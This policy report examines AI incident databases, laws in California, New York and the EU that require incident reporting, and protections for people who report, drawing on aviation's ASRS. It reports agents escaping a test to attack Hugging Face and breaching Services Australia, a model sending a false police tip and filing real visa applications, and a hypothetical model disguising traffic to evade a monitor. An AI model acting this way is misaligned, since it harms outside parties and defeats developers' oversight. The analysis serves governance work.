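
Mengesha and colleagues describe six conditions that a harm must meet to enter a database. Someone must notice it, recognise that AI was involved, make a record and pass that record to someone who reports it. The database must then pick up the report and judge it to be within scope. If each condition excluded half of the harms that met the previous ones, fewer than 2% would enter the database (0.5⁶).

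A fatal robotaxi crash in an American city easily makes it into public incident databases. A credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country with little English-language press probably doesn't, because each victim sees only a rejected application. Near misses inside a frontier developer usually go unrecorded because the developer doesn't disclose them.

Contributors also bias the AIID. Anyone can read it for free, anywhere, but its contents depend on a few people and the newspapers they read. By May 2024, four named people had submitted about half of its incidents, according to Agarwal and Nene, and The Guardian was the most common source.

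Daniel Atherton, lead editor of the AIID, reported that the database added 108 incident numbers between November 2025 and January 2026, and 148 between May and July. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) warns that clusters in the later batch partly reflect what he chose to research. He had worked backwards through local reporting on manipulated media in Kosovo, which produced at least 15 of the new entries. Those could account for more than a third of the increase.

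News outlets don't always repeat such warnings. TechRound reported that recorded AI harm had "reached a new level" because the AIID had logged 346 cases in 2025, of which 179 involved deepfakes. The OECD monitor reports that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share accounts for the growing volume of news but not for the growing use of AI, so its decline is not evidence of safety.

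### Who uses the records

Journalists, researchers, teachers and companies that assess AI risks all use the AIID. McGregor says that its work has enabled thousands of people to build better and safer systems, but he names no product that a company changed because of an entry. The best evidence of an effect comes from a 2023 study by Feffer and colleagues, who found that using the AIID in an undergraduate machine learning course improved students' understanding of AI harms and increased their sense of urgency about them. The study does not show that the database prevents incidents.

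The AIID clearly influences the news. In 2026 an AIID blog post called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later The Guardian reported in a headline that a study had found such fraud on an industrial scale. McGregor lists this among the database's achievements. Abraham and colleagues, who include McGregor, treat it as a warning, because an informal blog post had gained the authority of a study. The second view is more convincing, because the AIID cannot measure how common fraud is.

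### What engineers can learn from news reports

Critics of the AIID argue that news stories rarely contain enough technical detail for an engineer to avoid the same mistake. Its editors responded by inviting the companies involved to explain what happened, and in 2023 began tagging public responses.

In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) examined all 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in the AIID as of March 2025. They grouped the incidents by developer, deployer and harmed party, then studied the responses. Only 48 incidents had a response, with 163 reports tagged as responses. Even these may contain little that is useful to engineers, because a company's statement counts as a response if it merely acknowledges the incident.

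Many incidents involving systems that a large technology company had both built and operated drew few or no formal responses. Incidents with unknown developers, mostly deepfakes, created the most demand for new laws. Some companies may have responded without anyone submitting the statement to the AIID. Still, the results suggest that publicly naming a company is not enough to make it share what it knows.

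McGregor says legal liability discourages companies from publishing frank accounts of their failures, which could become evidence against them in court. He advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers help turn them into engineering requirements. This could make a company's own products safer, but other developers would learn nothing from it.

The databases' maintainers also argue that a past incident can be useful without much technical detail. In *Matching Incidents to Use Cases*, Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton (2026) argue that many AI systems cause harm when someone uses them for a purpose they cannot handle reliably, rather than because they are defective like faulty software. The researchers conclude that a company should look for incidents that resemble its planned use.

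Trustible, a company that sells tools for managing AI risks, has built a way to find past incidents relevant to a customer's planned use of AI. For each incident, a language model writes a short statement of what the system was meant to do, as if nobody had deployed it yet. The model writes a similar statement for the planned use, and software compares the two by meaning. A company planning to introduce a coding assistant could then find an incident in which a different assistant reproduced unlicensed code, which a search by product name would miss.

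This works well for a manager deciding whether to use AI for a task, but less well for an engineer at a frontier developer who has to stop agents escaping from a test. Atherton classed only 11 of the 148 entries from May to July 2026 under agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. Kornilova and colleagues give no figures on how often the matches are relevant or whether customers act on them. They also warn that finding no match is not evidence that a planned use is safe, because the database mostly contains events that attracted media or academic attention.

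## Legal duties to report incidents

Incident databases depend on information that is already public. Reporting laws can cover more incidents, because they require developers to tell an authority about ones that nobody else may have noticed. The European Union and California already have such laws for frontier developers, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. The two American laws mostly require a report only after a death or injury, so they would probably not have covered three of the best-known incidents of 2026.

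### The parts of a reporting duty

Wei and Heim (*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, 2025) examine how nine American industries report incidents: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe each reporting system by seven design choices. The right-hand column below uses the same seven to describe New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, based on the State Senate's text.

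| Dimension | Options | New York's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning from incidents, or holding companies to account | Mainly keeping the authorities informed, with fines for silence |
| Who reports and who receives | Companies, employees, users, victims, third parties, governments | Frontier developers must report and anyone may; an office in the Department of Financial Services receives |
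| Type of incident | Safety, security, rights | Safety, and theft of a model if somebody is hurt |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, exposure to a hazard, near miss, harm | Mostly harm |
| Enforcement | Mandatory or voluntary | Mandatory for developers |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential, anonymous | Confidential |
| What happens next | Sharing, public disclosure, audit, regulatory action | The office reviews the report and may pass it to other agencies |

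Two further details matter a great deal in practice: the event that starts the clock, and how long the developer then has to report.

Few reporting systems pursue both learning and accountability, because a company that expects a fine will be less candid about its mistakes. Wei and Heim therefore suggest that a government with both goals may need two systems. In the industries they studied, regulators usually receive mandatory reports, while agencies that cannot punish anyone tend to run voluntary reporting systems.

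Mandatory reports can supply most of an authority's information. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that manufacturers, who are legally required to report, file 90% of the reports in MedWatch, the US Food and Drug Administration's main database. Voluntary systems can fail for lack of participants. Only 23 of about 800 American railroad companies joined a confidential programme for reporting close calls, although its designers had copied a very successful one in aviation.

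Mandatory reporting systems usually cover only severe harm, so they leave out most incidents. In one hospital study, 82% of reported incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm.

In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes combining three kinds of reporting. Organisations would have to report certain incidents and could choose to report others, and members of the public could submit their own reports. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's network, its developer would have to report the break-in. If a monitor stopped the agent before it got in, the developer could choose to report the near miss. The hospital could report strange traffic on its network before the developer knew anything had happened.

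Aviation provides some evidence that extra reporting channels help. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the US aviation authority receives reports of 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Most reports come through one system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supply 7% of the reports and add information to another 7% that others filed.

Having several reporting channels can also confuse the people who have to use them. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center deals with this by taking many kinds of reports, from oil spills to railroad accidents, and forwarding each to the right agency. In October 2026, EU governments backed a similar single entry point in each member state for cybersecurity and data incidents, according to The Legal 500's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), though the European Parliament still had to adopt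 its position.

### What the laws require

California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. Both laws require developers to report a "critical safety incident", which means any of four events:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), alters them or copies them, and a death or injury results.
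- A catastrophic risk becomes reality. This means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident in which a model helps to create a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

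Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents "without undue delay". This category normally includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The EU's Code of Practice, which a company can sign to help show that it complies with the Act, sets deadlines for these reports. Article 73 separately requires incident reporting for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants.

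| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act with its Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025 for general-purpose models |
| Who reports | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Developers of models with systemic risk |
| Trigger | The four events above | The same four events | Death, or serious harm to health, critical infrastructure, rights, property or the environment; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
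| Clock starts | On discovery | When the developer determines, or has facts that support a reasonable belief, that an incident occurred | When the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
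| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

California's statute requires all frontier developers to report incidents, as ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence* states, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) applies the duty only to large ones. The penalties, however, apply to fewer developers than the duty does. In New York, the attorney general can seek a fine for a missing report only from a large frontier developer, one with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still report, but it faces no fine under that clause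 if it doesn't.

The reports can be very short. Both states ask for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. A developer doesn't have to give the cause, the fix, or the date it noticed the problem.

The Code of Practice asks signatories to send an initial report, then an update at least every four weeks while the incident remains unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Wei and Heim think phased reports may suit severe AI incidents, because officials can decide early whether to act while the developer continues to investigate. New York lets developers amend their first report but doesn't require them to.

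Very little of this information reaches anyone outside government. Both American laws exempt the reports from public-records requests. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) provides for an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information to the governor and leading legislators, starting in 2028. The state office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review reports from the public.

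These laws therefore turn a developer's private knowledge into a club good, shared only among government agencies. Sharing it this way may be enough to alert the police or an emergency service. But a rival that runs the same kind of test won't learn how to avoid the same failure. Neither law requires the developer to notify the company or person whose systems its model damaged.

### The federal position in the United States

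In mid-September 2026 no federal law generally required developers to report dangerous behaviour by their models, according to a Reuters explainer published by CNA. More general laws cover some incidents. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal information. An AI model that sends a false tip to the police would probably trigger neither duty.

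The White House began demanding reports in October, after Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but when the form failed to load, it found and used the real one. The department processed none of the applications.

President Trump had set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI policy, a few days earlier. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) relays an Axios report that the Force considered disclosing and remedying incidents a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step. The Force's statement specified no penalty or means of enforcement. Without a statute, it is hard to identify which law a company would break by not reporting an incident. The government could still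 pressure the company, for example through its contracts.

On 15 October the Force held its first formal meeting and put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Defense Department, in charge of building a reporting system meant to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, writes that the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. Two days later the Force's chairman, Jay Clayton, cited the visa applications as an example of why the Force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk (2026). If the 120 days run from the October meeting, the Force's recommendations are due by 12 February 2027.

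Progress since then has been modest. On 4 November Michael promised that the government would set out "in the next week or two" the laws that already apply to AI laboratories (The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*). At a meeting on 12 November he described progress on national reporting standards, and officials discussed how infrastructure companies could report attacks without fear of legal consequences (CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*).

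On 3 December the companies that had signed the White House accord agreed with the administration to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The milestones listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) do not include a process for reporting incidents.

The most detailed federal document on reporting is still the voluntary one of 16 October, in which NIST, NSA and CISA defined control incidents and near misses. The agencies ask companies to inform affected parties, the government and the public, to set up channels through which outsiders can report incidents to them, and to score each incident by severity. They list severity scores as an area for future work, so for now two companies may score the same event differently.

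Hoefer (2026) adds in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the practices call for tamper-resistant logs, root-cause analysis and reports on what the company learned. Engineers elsewhere would find these much more useful than the short and plain statement New York requires.

Voluntary federal guidance could become binding in New York. The state office may designate federal guidance as a substitute for its own reporting rule if the guidance is at least as strict and has a deadline substantially equivalent to New York's 72 hours. A developer that opts for the substitute then violates state law if it doesn't follow the guidance.

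### Proposals that are not yet law

In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress. The bill would require any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Three of the four triggers for a report involve no harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights, a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls, and loss of control. The bill doesn't define loss of control precisely, so the term might cover every agent that breaks out of its test environment.

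The bill would also replace the reporting rules in California, New York and Illinois. A single federal rule would save developers from filing several reports about one event, but the bill provides no money for the office that would read the federal reports. If Congress passed the bill without funding that office, the states would stop receiving reports before the federal government could make much use of the ones it received.

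Another federal bill would require companies to report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill", CNA reported.

Australia's government has promised to consider requiring companies to report AI security incidents within set periods, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which relays a report in The Guardian. In November 2026 the government accepted all 18 recommendations of an urgent review that followed a breach by an OpenAI agent. It also plans to create an AI safety regulator and will consider a criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable measures to prevent harm.

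### Three incidents under each set of rules

The breach that prompted the Australian review happened in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent gained access to data from Services Australia, which runs the country's Medicare portal, and from three other systems. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the government in mid-September. The prime minister described the privacy consequences as minor.

In July, OpenAI agents got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. Also in July, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic noticed in late September and told them in early October, as Hoefer recounts.

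The table shows how each set of rules would probably treat the three incidents if it had applied at the time and place.

| | Hugging Face | Services Australia | Philadelphia police |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | 11–13 July | June | July |
| Developer knew | 20 July | August | Late September |
| California and New York | Probably not reportable | Probably not reportable | Not reportable |
| EU Code of Practice | Probably reportable within 5 days | Reportable within 5 days if the breach was serious | Probably not reportable |
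| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Probably reportable within 72 hours | Probably reportable within 72 hours | Reportable only on a broad reading of "loss of control" |
| Federal practices (voluntary) | Control incident | Control incident | Control incident |

The Hugging Face breach would be reportable under the American state laws only if it met the trigger for deception, because nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. The agents got around OpenAI's controls, but that would count only if they had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI, which had an obvious interest in the answer, would have been the first to judge whether they had.

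The false tip could have sent police after an innocent person. The state laws don't cover it because no injury resulted. It fits the federal definition of a control incident much better, since the agencies' examples include unauthorised communication with outsiders.

### What a clock that starts at discovery leaves out

The delay before an affected party hears about an incident includes both the time the developer takes to discover the incident and the time it then takes to report it. The deadlines above limit only the reporting time. In the Australian case, OpenAI was unaware of the breach for at least a month of the 84 days that passed. It then took between about ten days and six weeks to tell the government, so it would have missed a deadline of 72 hours or 5 days, and perhaps one of 15 days.

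Anthropic's conduct in the Philadelphia case looks better by this measure. It told the police within about two weeks of detecting the tip, so it might well have met a 15-day deadline. The police complained of a delay of roughly two months, but most of that passed before Anthropic noticed the tip, and so before the 15 days would have started.

A deadline can even favour a developer that pays less attention. The following numbers are invented:

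| | Developer that monitors closely | Developer that barely monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Days until it discovers the incident | 1 | 70 |
| Days from discovery to report | 4 | 2 |
| Total delay | 5 | 72 |
| Meets a 72-hour deadline | No | Yes |

The duty may also discourage monitoring. Suppose that monitoring costs a company 2 and raises its chance of discovering an incident from 20% to 80%, and that each discovery saves the company 5 in damage. Without a reporting duty, monitoring is worth 0.6 × 5 = 3 to the company, which is more than it costs. If the company must also report each incident it discovers, at a cost of 3 in legal fees and bad publicity, monitoring is worth only 0.6 × (5 − 3) = 1.2. A company that considers only its own costs will then stop monitoring, and the authorities will receive fewer reports than if it had continued.

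New York's "reasonable belief" standard partly solves this problem because a developer that has seen logs of its agent inside another company's network can't delay the deadline by declining to reach a conclusion. It doesn't help when a developer never reads the logs.

The RAISE Act also indirectly requires large frontier developers to look for incidents. Each must publish a framework describing how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and the attorney general can seek a fine if the developer doesn't follow it. But the developer writes its own framework, so it can promise little. An explicit duty to review agents' logs within, say, a week would be stronger.

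Lawmakers could also count the reporting deadline from when the incident occurs. That would reward early detection, but it could punish a developer for missing something that no reasonable monitoring would have caught. A better rule might keep counting from discovery and require developers to report when the incident began, when they noticed it, and who found it. The authority could then impose a larger fine if a victim had to tell the developer about an incident that ordinary monitoring should have revealed.

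Reducing the cost of reporting would also help. In the worked example, if legal protection lowered that cost from 3 to 1, monitoring would be worth 0.6 × (5 − 1) = 2.4, and the company would again choose to pay for it.

### How broad the trigger should be

The Frontier Model Forum's main objection to broad reporting rules is that trivial reports will bury the serious ones. Whether that happens depends on how many reports a rule would produce. Based on the disclosures that Mitiga's co-founder counted, a duty to report every unauthorised action that reached an outside party would have produced about 15 reports between July and October 2026, or about one a week, which even a small office could read. The true number is probably higher, because the count includes only voluntary disclosures, but it would have to be many times higher to overwhelm officials.

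The objection is much stronger for near misses. Wei and Heim cite a healthcare estimate that near misses can be up to 300 times as common as harmful events. At that ratio, 15 incidents could mean up to 4,500 near misses. Nobody knows whether the ratio is similar for AI agents, but a company that blocks thousands of forbidden actions a day could easily send an authority more reports than it can read. GovAI, a think tank whose work Hoefer cites, nevertheless recommends extending reporting to near misses. Companies could report them in periodic summaries, grouped by cause, and file separate reports only for the most serious.

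The Forum also fears that companies will tell each other less about flaws if doing so can create a duty to report. This is a good reason to tie the duty to events. Wei and Heim distinguish an issue, such as a weakness in a safeguard, from an incident, in which the weakness caused harm or could have. A jailbreak that a researcher finds in a test is an issue, so developers could keep exchanging jailbreaks without filing reports. They would have to report only if somebody used one to cause harm.

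Narrow triggers also have a drawback, because companies can dispute whether they apply. When American rules left it unclear which documents about safety defects car manufacturers had to hand over, some manufacturers denied that the defects existed or that they concerned safety. One of them later recalled vehicles for the same problem that regulators had identified. The phrase "materially increased catastrophic risk" in the California and New York laws and the exception for tests designed to provoke deception could lead to similar disputes.

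A better trigger would be an agent entering a system without the owner's permission, because an outsider could check this with help from the owner's logs. That rule would cover both the Hugging Face and Australian cases without anyone having to estimate the risk of a catastrophe. The Philadelphia case would need a further rule for unauthorised messages to public authorities, since the police accept tips from anyone.

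### What data-breach laws achieved

Companies have had to report some computer failures for many years, so researchers can measure whether such a duty changes how companies behave. According to Wei and Heim, a 2023 study by Kesari found that consumer complaints about identity theft fell by 10.1% on average when states required companies to report breaches to the attorney general.

Wei and Heim suggest that the duty may have deterred companies from unsafe practices. If so, a reporting law can prevent harm even when nobody outside government learns anything from the reports. That is somewhat encouraging for the California and New York laws, whose reports stay confidential. But complaints are an imperfect measure of theft, because many victims never complain and others don't know how a thief got their data.

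Kesari's study also shows that a badly drafted exception can weaken a reporting law. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data because a thief cannot normally read it. Companies then failed to report breaches in which the thief had stolen the encryption key along with the data. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

AI incident reporting laws may have a weaker effect than breach laws. A company that loses customers' data can expect some of them to notice strange charges on their bank accounts, which makes it risky to hide the breach. An AI developer that stays silent runs a smaller risk of exposure. The Philadelphia police, for example, had no easy way to tell that a model had sent the tip. Breach laws apply to so many companies that Kesari had enough cases to detect a change of 10%. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a state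 could not measure a similar effect on AI incidents for many years.

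## Protecting those who report

An honest incident report states what failed, when the company noticed and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor could use the same document to establish what the company knew and when. A rival could quote it to customers. The company's lawyers therefore have a reason to delete the most useful sentence, such as an admission that engineers had known about a faulty network filter since March.

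Wei and Heim report that individuals and companies commonly name legal uncertainty and fear of liability among their main reasons for not reporting. Firms that expect a lawsuit may keep fewer records. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to file incident reports if the law protected the reports from discovery, the process by which one side in a lawsuit obtains the other's documents. Survey answers don't always match behavior, but American aviation has 50 years of evidence about what people actually do.

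### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

In December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain near Washington, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

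The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. After six months it had received no reports, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. On an early form, the FAA promised not to discipline people who reported within five days, with exceptions such as recklessness and gross negligence. If pilots had that promise from the start, it wasn't enough to get them to report. Their union said that the FAA could not receive the reports because it also punished pilots, and suggested NASA, which had aviation experts but no power over anyone's licence.

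NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began work in April 1976. The FAA pays most of the cost. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how staff process a report:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else sends NASA a form. The top part, called the ID strip, contains the sender's name and address.
2. Two analysts read the report within five working days. If it describes a hazard, they can send an alert, without names, to an organisation that could fix it.
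3. An analyst may telephone the sender to clarify details.
4. NASA returns the date-stamped strip to the sender as proof of filing and keeps no copy.
5. Analysts remove anything else that could identify the people involved, add the report to the public database if they have selected it for further analysis, and destroy the original.

Fewer than 20% of reports enter the database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*. The analysts are mostly retired aviation staff, and NASA doesn't let them hold continuing jobs with the FAA or an airline. In 2021 the FAA said that nobody had breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

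The immunity has two parts, which the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out. First, the FAA may not use a report, or information derived from it, to punish anyone. Second, if the FAA learns of the violation in some other way, it can still record it but will not impose a fine or suspend a licence, provided that:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it didn't involve a crime or an accident, or reveal that the person was unqualified;
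- the FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years;
- the person sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they noticed it or should have noticed it.

Suppose a pilot accidentally climbs above the assigned altitude and a controller sees it on radar. If the pilot reports to NASA within three days, the FAA can use the radar data to record a violation, but the pilot keeps the licence and pays no fine. If the pilot waits three weeks, the FAA can impose a penalty, though it still can't use the report as evidence. Neither protection applies to accidents or crimes, and NASA forwards reports of those to the authorities with names attached.

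### Whether the system changed anything

By April 2026 the ASRS had received over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, roughly one for every 280 reports. It cannot require anyone to act on an alert. In 2023, for instance, it warned that pilots at Los Angeles airport could mistake a closed area for a taxiway. The airport promised to enlarge the painted X on the pavement and move it closer to the runway.

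Many alerts produce nothing so clear. Connell (2016), in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System*, gives figures for the 2,212 alerts that the ASRS issued from 2006 to 2015. It received 939 responses:

| Response | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Took action because of the alert | 21% |
| Began action because of the alert but had not finished | 11% |
| Had already begun to act before the alert | 15% |
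| Disputed the facts | 22% |
| Found too little information to act on | 12% |
| Other | 19% |

The ASRS therefore knew of about 300 responses in which an alert had led to action. Some recipients who never replied may also have acted. Anonymity partly explains the many disputes over facts, since a recipient can't question the person who saw the problem.

The system's reports also influenced general rules. NASA says the ASRS had considerable input into the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from non-essential conversation during critical parts of a flight. It also says an alert about an oscillating wing contributed to action by the FAA's aircraft certification service. NASA runs the system and so is not a neutral judge, but it admits that nobody can know how many accidents the system prevented. Flying also became safer over those 50 years for many other reasons, including better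 aircraft and training. There is therefore good evidence that protection produces reports and that some reports lead to repairs, but much weaker evidence of how many lives this saved.

### How far hospital ratios apply to AI

The United crew's mistake in 1974 was a near miss, as are most of the incidents reported to the ASRS. NASA's *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* explains that near misses are easier to learn from than accidents because they happen often, the crew survives to describe them, and they rarely expose anyone to legal liability.

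The third advantage is weaker for an AI developer. If an agent finds an open route to the internet in March and a monitor stops the agent, nobody has a reason to sue. But if another agent uses the same route in June and damages a hospital's records, the March report becomes evidence that the company knew about the route. Reports of near misses may therefore need legal protection more in AI than in aviation.

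Nobody knows how many harmless incidents there are. The hospital figures that Wei and Heim cite give very different ratios, depending on what counts as harm. In the study where 82% of reported incidents caused no harm, there were four to five harmless incidents for every harmful one, but more than 80 for every one that caused major harm. The other estimate goes up to 300.

Applying any of these ratios to AI raises further problems. The hospital study separates incidents by whether they harmed a patient, but the US agencies define an AI near miss by whether an agent breached a control. Hospital staff make most of their mistakes one at a time, whereas a developer may run a thousand copies of the same agent. If a faulty filter lets all of them find the same open port and a monitor stops each one, the developer could count a thousand near misses or one. Software can also log every action it blocks,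 while a hospital incident enters the statistics only if somebody writes it up.

AI companies disclosed roughly 30 unauthorised actions between July and October 2026. Only about half were near misses that stayed inside the company, and the rest reached an outside party. Near misses may be rarer in AI than in hospitals, but it seems more likely that companies mainly disclosed the cases they could not keep private.

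The hospital figures do support the weaker claim that a reporting system limited to serious harm misses most of the events people could learn from. They don't justify a forecast of how many reports an AI authority would receive, and they don't show that preventing common near misses would prevent rare catastrophes, which may have different causes. For example, a company would learn little from an agent's unintended internet access about whether its model could help someone make a pathogen.

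### What AI laws protect now

The ASRS combines several protections that people often treat as a single "safe harbour" for reporting, but a law can grant one without the others. California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents. The table lists what each law gives in return.

| Protection | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Limits access to reports on internal use of models | Limits access to reports on internal use of models | Confidential channels for employees |
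| Exemption from public-records requests | Incident reports, risk assessments, employees' reports | Incident reports, risk assessments | Specified information related to the act |
| Bar on use in court | None in the official summary | None in the reporting section | None in the official summary |
| Lower penalty for those who report | None in the official summary | None in the reporting section | None in the official summary |
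| Protection from an employer's retaliation | Certain employees | None specific to AI | Certain employees, plus a wider rule in general whistleblower law |

**Confidentiality** limits who sees a report or who learns its author's name. The ASRS keeps names from the regulator, but under the state laws the government learns the company's name. In California, officials can pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, the office that receives reports must consider sending them to the attorney general, who can seek fines. A developer in New York that reports its own mistake may therefore be informing the official who could punish it.

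An **exemption from public-records requests** stops journalists, rivals and others from getting a report by asking the government for it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) also exempts reports that employees make under its whistleblower rules. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* summarises a similar change to Illinois's Freedom of Information Act. These exemptions disadvantage victims, because a person whose data an agent copied can't use a public-records request to find out.

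A **bar on use in court** would stop a plaintiff or prosecutor from relying on the report, but none of the three states appears to provide one. Kolt and colleagues propose safe harbours against liability that arises from taking part in a reporting system. They would combine these with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting, which independent auditors could help detect. Without the penalties, a company could file a misleading report and keep the protection.

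**Reduced penalties** reward reporting. New York fines large developers for failing to report, but its reporting section offers no benefit to those that do. California's nearest equivalent is a good-faith exception to its ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which covers statements that a developer made honestly and reasonably. The exception protects a company that gets its first account wrong, but not one that correctly reports its own negligence.

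The federal practices of October 2026 invite voluntary reports to NIST, NSA and CISA. None of these agencies regulates AI developers, so the arrangement resembles the one in aviation, where pilots report to NASA rather than to their regulator, the FAA. But voluntary guidance can't stop a court or a regulator from using a report, so company lawyers would have reason to treat the invitation with caution. Pilots have somewhat more protection, because a federal regulation bars the FAA from using their reports to NASA to punish them.

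### Employees who report

An engineer may know about an incident that the company has decided not to report. The protection against retaliation is the only one above written for engineers in that position.

California prohibits frontier developers from silencing or punishing certain employees who disclose information to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give these employees a way to report anonymously within the company. An employee who sues successfully can recover attorney's fees, which makes it more practical to sue a rich employer.

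The law would have done little to protect an OpenAI employee who wanted to warn Australia in August 2026 that an agent had breached Services Australia. Its list of recipients doesn't include foreign governments, victims or journalists. The employee could have gone to California's attorney general, but a breach with minor privacy consequences might not have qualified as a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act.

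The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* applies the state's AI-specific protections to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents". That covers a member of the safety team but probably not a network engineer who notices strange traffic. The state also amended its general Whistleblower Act to prohibit retaliation for good-faith disclosures, which may close some of that gap. McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight* adds that companies must tell employees about their rights by displaying a notice or sending one each year.

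According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), California's law includes employee protections, while New York's requires developers to register but has no such protections. An employee in New York would have to rely on general whistleblower law. In the EU, Article 87 of the AI Act extends the Union's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the act.

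People outside a company may also need protection. The California report on frontier AI by Bommasani and colleagues recommended safe harbours for independent evaluators and protection for whistleblowers. New York lets any member of the public report an incident, but its reporting section doesn't protect an outside researcher from a lawsuit by the developer.

A system like the ASRS could give AI engineers another option. They would report near misses to a body that has no power to punish and that would remove their names and their employer's. However, anonymity is weak protection among so few developers, and the engineers would have less bargaining power than pilots had in 1975. Unions help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes, and Wei and Heim observe that the AI industry has almost no unions.

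### One report under two rules

Suppose that in March 2027 a New York developer discovers that a model has disguised its network traffic to get past a monitor. Because this happened during ordinary training and showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, the developer must report it even though nobody was hurt. In its report, the developer admits that engineers had switched off a second filter to save time, contrary to its published safety framework. In August the model breaks into a hospital's network through the same gap, and the hospital sues.

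| Who wants to use the March report | New York's law | A rule modelled on the ASRS |
|---|---|---|
| A journalist who requests public records | The state can refuse | Can read an anonymised version if it enters the database |
| The attorney general, who wants to fine the developer | May receive the report and use it | Can't use it, but can act on the same facts from another source |
| The hospital, which wants to prove what the developer knew | Can ask the court to make the developer hand over its copy | Can't get a named copy from the recipient, but can ask for the developer's |
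| A rival that uses the same kind of filter | Receives nothing directly | May receive an alert |

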